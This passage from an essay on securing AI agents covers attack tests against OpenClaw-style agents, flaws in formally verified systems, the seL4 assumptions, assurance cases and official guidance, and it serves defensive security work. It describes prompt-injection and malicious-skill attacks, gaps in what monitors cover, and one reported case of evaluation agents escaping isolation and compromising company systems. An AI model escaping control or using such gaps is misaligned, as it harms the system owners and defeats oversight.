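The researchers classified the attacks already knowing how each one had worked. They write that the principles "could have prevented" the attacks, but they did not rebuild any of the agents to test this. Some of the agents could not yet have been rebuilt this way. For the attack on ChatGPT's Operator, for example, the researchers recommend sandboxing or information-flow control but add that building such a mechanism for language models is an open problem. The list also includes only successful attacks. To estimate how much least privilege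 helps, we would need to know how often attacks fail against agents that follow it.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped their isolated environments and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no outside attacker was directing them. The researchers attribute this partly to a shared service that the agents were allowed to use and that the checks on their network access did not cover.

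### A test of claimed protections

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the protections that developers describe work in practice. It studied OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, has access to files and online accounts, and gains abilities through add-ons called skills, which anyone can publish. IronClaw is a version designed for security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small one. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

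The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios. In eleven, the attacker is someone who may send the agent messages, and in the other five, the attacker supplies a malicious skill. Each test began from the same clean copy of a virtual machine. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attacker's goal occurred, such as a change to a protected file, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. The agents used their default or recommended settings and an open-weight Qwen model. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials.

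The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
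| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw's documentation includes a formal threat model, and the software enforces some policies, but every attack worked. One reason was a gap between the documentation and the code. For example, the component that audits skills recognised only one way of writing a risky instruction.

The sandboxing results fit Goel's "high" rating for that defence, at least on attacks that a sandbox is supposed to stop. Only 2 of the 15 sandboxing attacks succeeded against the three agents that had a sandbox (OpenClaw doesn't use one by default). But 11 of the 16 attacks worked on NemoClaw, even though it puts the entire agent in a sandbox. Five of those worked because nothing inside the sandbox separated one user or skill from another. A company that chose NemoClaw because experts rate sandboxing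 highly would still have been exposed to most of the attacks.

With the Qwen model, none of the four agents stopped one user from obtaining another user's secret. The developer of a personal assistant can legitimately assume that it has only one user, and so trust everyone who can message it. But that assumption becomes false as soon as the owner lets a colleague message the assistant too.

The totals are not attack success rates, because Pirch and colleagues chose the scenarios to probe particular protections and counted an attack that worked once in three trials the same as one that always worked. The model also mattered more for OpenClaw than their conclusion suggests. They write that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. When they repeated the tests with GPT-5.5 without adapting the prompts, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw,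 but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw.

I would not count those eleven failed attacks as protection, though, and neither would a proof that treats the model as untrusted.

The researchers had stopped adapting their prompts to save money, but an attacker can rewrite a prompt that the model refuses. In one IronClaw test, access control failed when GPT-5.5 retrieved another user's secret, even though the model blacked out part of it in the reply.

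### Bugs in three verified systems

Few agents have correctness proofs, so most of the evidence on how verified software fails comes from other programs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The prototypes' developers had machine-checked proofs that clients get consistent answers.

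The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of those made servers crash or hang. For example, Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's text contained any, so a client could insert extra commands into one request, as in SQL injection.

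Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make a client see a reply without the request that caused it, which the proof was supposed to rule out. The developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but the program as built did not meet that condition.

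Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet discards duplicate requests, but its specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate handling by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If a bank used such a program, a repeated request could move money twice without contradicting the proof. IronFleet's developers did not accept this as a bug. They knew about the omission, and their definition of consistency did not include handling each request exactly once.

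The last three bugs were in the verification tools. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. Mismatched software libraries in the IronFleet package could cause such a crash.

Fonseca and colleagues also looked for bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers agree with each other, and found none. They sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that companies use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The total bug counts for verified and unverified systems are not comparable, because the unverified ones have far more features and users. But the proofs covered the protocols, and the absence of bugs found there is good evidence that the proofs worked.

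Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A verified component violates its proven property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the verifier hides that mistake. The interface code has no such second check, but it is usually a few hundred lines long, so testers can concentrate on it. Their test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, although they built it using what they learned from finding those bugs.

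### Wi-Fi encryption and two separate proofs

The security proofs for WPA2, the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic, left a gap between two of its parts. In the handshake, a device and a router exchange four messages to agree on a key. They then encrypt each piece of traffic with that key and a number that must never repeat while the key is in use. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a white paper on an attack on WPA2, notes that both the handshake and the encryption method had formal proofs of security.

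In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the packet number to zero. The device then reused packet numbers, and the attacker could decrypt messages without knowing the password. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the handshake and the encryption had been proved secure separately, but the flaw lay in how they interact.

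According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020), Vanhoef and Piessens proposed fixes and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that defeated both their own fixes and the IEEE's. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, including features that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving mode. The model exhibited the known attacks when the fixes were left out, and the researchers could prove that the keys stay secret when some of the later fixes were included.

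After informal arguments had failed, the remedy for an incomplete proof was a more complete proof. Trying to reproduce a known attack is also a useful check on a model, because if the attack cannot occur in the model, the model omits something important.

### Seven assumptions about an operating system

Engineers can look for such gaps more easily if the developers list what a proof assumes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it could serve as part of the trusted computing base under an agent's sandbox. Its developers have proved properties of its C code and, for some processors, of the compiled program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven assumptions:

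- Assembly code: about 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- Hardware: the processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Hardware management: the kernel handles the processor's caches correctly.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct initial state.
- Virtual memory: the developers have identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally. The prover does not check that their list is complete.
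- Devices: no device that can access memory directly overwrites the kernel.
- Side channels: the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers state that the last assumption is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak therefore covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but they consider the seven assumptions on the list much more likely to cause problems.

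According to the developers, "Assumptions are not limitations or problems", because a complete list lets people decide whether to trust a system by checking a few specific items. However, the side-channel assumption is a limitation for anyone whose attacker can measure time. The list is precise enough for an engineer to work through, and it can shrink. An earlier paper, *seL4*, assumed a correct compiler, but an automatic tool now verifies the compiled code on some processors.

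### Faults in verified software in 2026

Recent projects have found faults in much the same places. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes software that checks an AI system's permissions before it carries out an action. The proofs concern a specification that is separate from the running code. Comparing the two on random inputs revealed a real defect within the first 188 inputs. It lay at the boundary between two subsystems, and ordinary tests had missed it.

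The code and the specification then agreed on more than 70,000 random inputs, at least 10,000 for each of seven properties. If the inputs were independent, the rate of disagreement for each property is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. As with tests of prompt injection, the bound does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. Such defects are less likely in Garby and colleagues' interpreter for agents because their theorems are about the program that actually runs.

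In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified checkers for solvers' answers. Wu and colleagues' monitor uses this kind of solver to test actions against rules. Independent reviewers found defects in the checkers' specifications, including some in published standards. They also found a spurious proof, which arose where two trusted components read the same text. The researchers recommend testing such components against each other. Similarly, if an agent's monitor and its web tool interpret a web address differently, the monitor may approve one site while the tool contacts another.

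*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to verify the standard library of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find missing safety annotations, misleading documentation and some incorrect calculations. In defence of the effort, the researchers say that existing tests were already good at finding memory errors, and that the proofs now exclude the targeted errors for all inputs within their scope, which no test could do.

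An engineer can use these cases to decide what to check first: the code around the verified part, the specification and the tools. The cases do not show how often verified software fails, because nobody has counted the verified programs in which every assumption held. The eleven attacks on agents have the same limitation.

*After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article about managing large numbers of known software flaws, argues that such failures make formal methods more valuable. A team that sorts bug reports under pressure will keep making wrong decisions, whereas a specification can rule out a whole category of bugs once. Mistakes then occur in the specification instead, so the article recommends reviewing changes to it as carefully as changes to code. If Alice's developer adds a second courier's site to the list that Fetch may contact, the proof about the monitor remains valid, but Alice's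 account number can now reach another company.

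## Using ratings, experiments and proofs together

The developer of Alice's assistant can prove that a monitor follows its rules, but needs other evidence that the rules and the surrounding software are right. An assurance case organises this evidence in a structured argument, which divides a precise security claim into smaller claims and links each of them to evidence and assumptions. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety.

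### An assurance case for the email example

Suppose the developer claims that *once the assistant has read untrusted content, Alice's account number does not leave in a web request*. The assistant has a fence, so the monitor withdraws Fetch before the first untrusted text arrives. The claim follows if four smaller claims are true:

- Design: a monitor that withdraws Fetch at that point, and never returns it, allows no web request afterwards.
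- Code: the running monitor makes the same decisions as the monitor in the design.
- Coverage: every web request and every read of untrusted content passes through the monitor.
- Threat model: the developer has identified all the untrusted sources, and an attacker cannot alter the monitor.

The developer also has to show that the assistant still works.

| Part | Main evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
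| Design | Theorem | The number leaves by a route that the claim doesn't mention |
| Code | Verification or testing | Faults in the verification tools, or cases nobody tested |
| Coverage | Inspection and recorded network traffic | Features that the tests never used |
| Threat model | Expert judgement | A source or attack that nobody thought of |
| Task completion | Experiments on ordinary emails | Users' emails differ from the test emails |

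The fence theorem supports the design claim but proves more than the claim needs. If the monitor refuses every call to Fetch, no request gets out, even if the language model obeys an email only when the account number ends in 7. The theorem excludes that case. The developer needs the full theorem for the stronger claim that an attacker learns nothing from any other tool call either. Some changes to the assistant could make either claim false. If the developer adds a tool for sending email, the account number could leave in a reply even if the claim about web requests still holds.

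Alice's monitor is small enough to test almost completely. Its decision depends on whether the assistant has read untrusted text and on which of two tools the model requests, so a tester can check all four cases. These tests would still miss a timing fault in which the model requests Fetch after the email has arrived but before the monitor has recorded the read. A proof about the code could rule out this fault if it accounted for simultaneous events. For a monitor with a long policy, testers can check only a sample of cases, so an attacker may find one they missed.

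To test coverage, the developer can record all traffic leaving Alice's computer while the assistant summarises emails with images, links and calendar invitations. A single web request that the monitor never received, such as one for an image, refutes the coverage claim. Finding no such request is evidence only about the features that the test emails used, and the next update of the mail program may add new features.

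No experiment can confirm that the list of untrusted sources is complete, so judging its completeness depends on expertise. A reviewer might ask who can write to Alice's calendar, or to the notes the assistant keeps between sessions. The developer should record these questions as well as the verdict, so that a second reviewer can look for any the first one missed.

These kinds of evidence cannot replace each other. Three thousand failed attacks add almost nothing to the design claim, which the theorem already establishes for every email. They don't show that the threat model is complete either, because testers usually write their attacks with the same threat model in mind. But a single successful attack shows that at least one part is false, and the monitor's log helps to find out which:

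- If the log contains no record of the web request, the coverage claim is false.
- If the monitor had recorded the untrusted read and still allowed the request, the code is wrong.
- If the monitor allowed the request because the developer had marked the source as trusted, the threat model is wrong.

The developer might also estimate how likely each part is to be false, say 0.1% for the design, 1% for the code, 5% for coverage and 10% for the threat model. The chance that at least one is false is then at most the sum, 16.1%, whether or not the parts fail independently. Removing all doubt about the design would lower this limit to 16.0%, while halving the doubt about the threat model would lower it to 11.1%. The percentages are guesses, and so is their sum, but even rough guesses can show where more work would help most, which here is on the threat model rather than the proof.

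### The Common Criteria

Evaluators of smart cards have combined proofs, tests and judgement for more than 20 years. They use the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for assessing the security of computer products, which defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL1 to EAL7). Only the top two require a formal model of the product's security policy.

| Level | Formal policy model | Attackers the product must resist | Independent check of the developer's tests |
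|---|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | No | Enhanced-basic | Sample |
| EAL5 | No | Moderate | Sample |
| EAL6 | Yes | High | Sample |
| EAL7 | Yes | High | Complete |

The levels in the third column describe the attackers' "attack potential". At EAL6 and EAL7, evaluators must do the standard's most demanding vulnerability analysis, even though the developer has supplied a proof. EAL7 also requires formal descriptions of the product's interfaces and high-level design. In practice, EAL7 currently suits only products with a narrow security function. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level that a company can likely afford for an existing product line. A company that wanted a formal model of an agent it already sells would therefore probably have to redesign the agent.

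Checking the formal model also takes judgement. Under the Common Criteria evaluators' manual, evaluators rerun the developer's proof and look for unproven assertions that might undermine it. They also compare the model with the product's official list of security requirements, and the product fails this step if the developer left even one out of the model. It is harder to decide whether the model represents each requirement accurately. In one of the manual's examples, a model that controls access only for groups is inaccurate because the requirement is to control access for each individual. Evaluators can insert deliberate errors to see whether the proof tools catch them, but according to the manual, this is not sufficient evidence that the tools are sound.

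The rule about omissions is fairly new. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2022), pointed out that under version 3.1 of the standard, developers chose which policies to model and evaluators had no criterion for objecting. A developer could therefore have proved something true but unimportant. The 2022 edition requires a model of all the product's security functions, which has been difficult for complex products.

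The Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), a guidance note for European certification, temporarily allows partial formal models for security chips and for Java Card platforms, which run several applications on one smart card. These two product types account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates of the past 20 years. A Java Card model must at least include the firewall that protects each application's data from the others. Evaluators still assess the whole product, including with a demanding vulnerability analysis, and the certificate must identify the parts that have a formal model. *Formal methods* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets requirements for the same transition.

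Evaluators could treat Alice's assistant the same way, by formally modelling the monitor and running attack tests on the whole system. However, an agent usually changes much more after certification than a smart card does. The theorem would still hold with a new model or tool, but someone would have to repeat the coverage tests.

### Official guidance and a research agenda

In January 2026, NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026) about securing agents. It noted that some organisations were already applying older security principles, such as least privilege, to agents.

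More detailed advice followed on 1 May, when CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), published by the Australian agency, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. That would rule out an assistant that holds an account number while reading strangers' email.

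The guidance also recommends threat modelling, continuous monitoring, human approval for actions with serious consequences, and a central service that checks the agent's authority at every request. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can reach functions that should have needed a new check. Checking every request resembles the formal requirement of complete mediation, but the agencies don't ask for a proof that a product satisfies it. They also write that current evaluation methods have such large gaps that reliable validation of agent security is "nearly impossible".

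When NIST announced Vassilev's theorem in June, it recommended that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly search for new adversarial prompts and that developers keep updating their guardrails in response. It also advised organisations to limit the damage of successful attacks and recover quickly. The theorem doesn't show that every set of guardrails fails, but the success of adaptive attacks justifies following this advice. Alice's developer could apply it by setting an alarm for any web request missing from the monitor's log. The alarm would come too late to protect the first account number, but it would show that the coverage claim was false.

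In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work on AI security. The experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. They ranked risk management for agents, which includes continuous monitoring, tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness.

Gekker and colleagues argue that agents will become too numerous and fast for people to watch most of their actions, and that a proof can rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities. They also expect AI programming tools to make verification much cheaper. They concede that verification cannot remove every risk, and that companies will not accept security measures that prevent useful work. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendation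 on formal verification could benefit that company. Independent reviewers at the research organisation RAND examined the paper with this conflict of interest in mind.

One proposed project is a proven limit on how much data an agent can upload. Such a limit could stop an agent from stealing a large model's weights, but almost any practical limit would let through Alice's eight-digit account number, which fits into 27 bits.

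The agenda and the allied guidance disagree about using agents to check each other. The allied agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so their approval should not be a main safeguard. This objection is convincing for prompt injection, because an email that fools one agent may well fool another that reads it. It is weaker if the second agent sees only the requested action, not the email.

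### Rules, tests or proofs first

Most of these sources recommend several kinds of protection, but they differ on which deserves the most effort, depending partly on who wrote them.

A company that rents an agent usually has nobody who can prove theorems about it or run thousands of attacks on it, but the company can still follow a design rule. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They advise against giving one agent all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Alice's unfenced assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent the leak through Fetch. The fence applies the same rule over time by removing external communication when untrusted content arrives.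 The specialists also want software to deny every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent satisfies such rules. A company may believe that its agent cannot communicate externally and overlook the images in its mail program. Many useful agents also need all three capabilities, and the rule doesn't indicate how dangerous a particular exception is. AWS also has a commercial interest in the guidance, which recommends Cedar, a policy language AWS developed. Even so, a company without specialists is probably better off with an imperfect rule it can apply this week than with a theorem about a different agent.

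Advocates of continuous testing start from the general agents people already use, whose models and tools change too often for a fixed argument to stay accurate. Vassilev aims to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Suppose finding a new attack costs £50,000 and each mailbox it opens is worth £100 to the attacker. The attack is then profitable only if it opens more than 500 mailboxes. If the developer detects and blocks it after 200, the attacker loses £30,000, even though every attempt before then succeeded.

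This reasoning applies better to the average user than to a valuable target. If one mailbox is worth £1 million, the attacker makes a profit before the developer notices anything. AI tools may also make attacks cheaper to find, and a developer cannot see how much attackers spend. In these cases, a limit that holds against every email is much more useful than making a successful email expensive to find.

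A proof about the monitor doesn't depend on which model is inside the agent, so the developer can replace the model without proving the theorem again. This is the main argument for spending the effort on proofs, at least for agents with narrow tasks. The usual objection is that most customers want general agents such as Codex, which Dongol's theorems don't cover.

But engineers can still prove a few narrow properties of a general agent. Gekker and colleagues propose verified networks that limit which computers an agent can reach, whatever the agent is trying to do. If the network's hardware and configuration match the proof, it could guarantee that a programming agent never contacts a server outside an approved list, though it would not establish that the agent serves its user.
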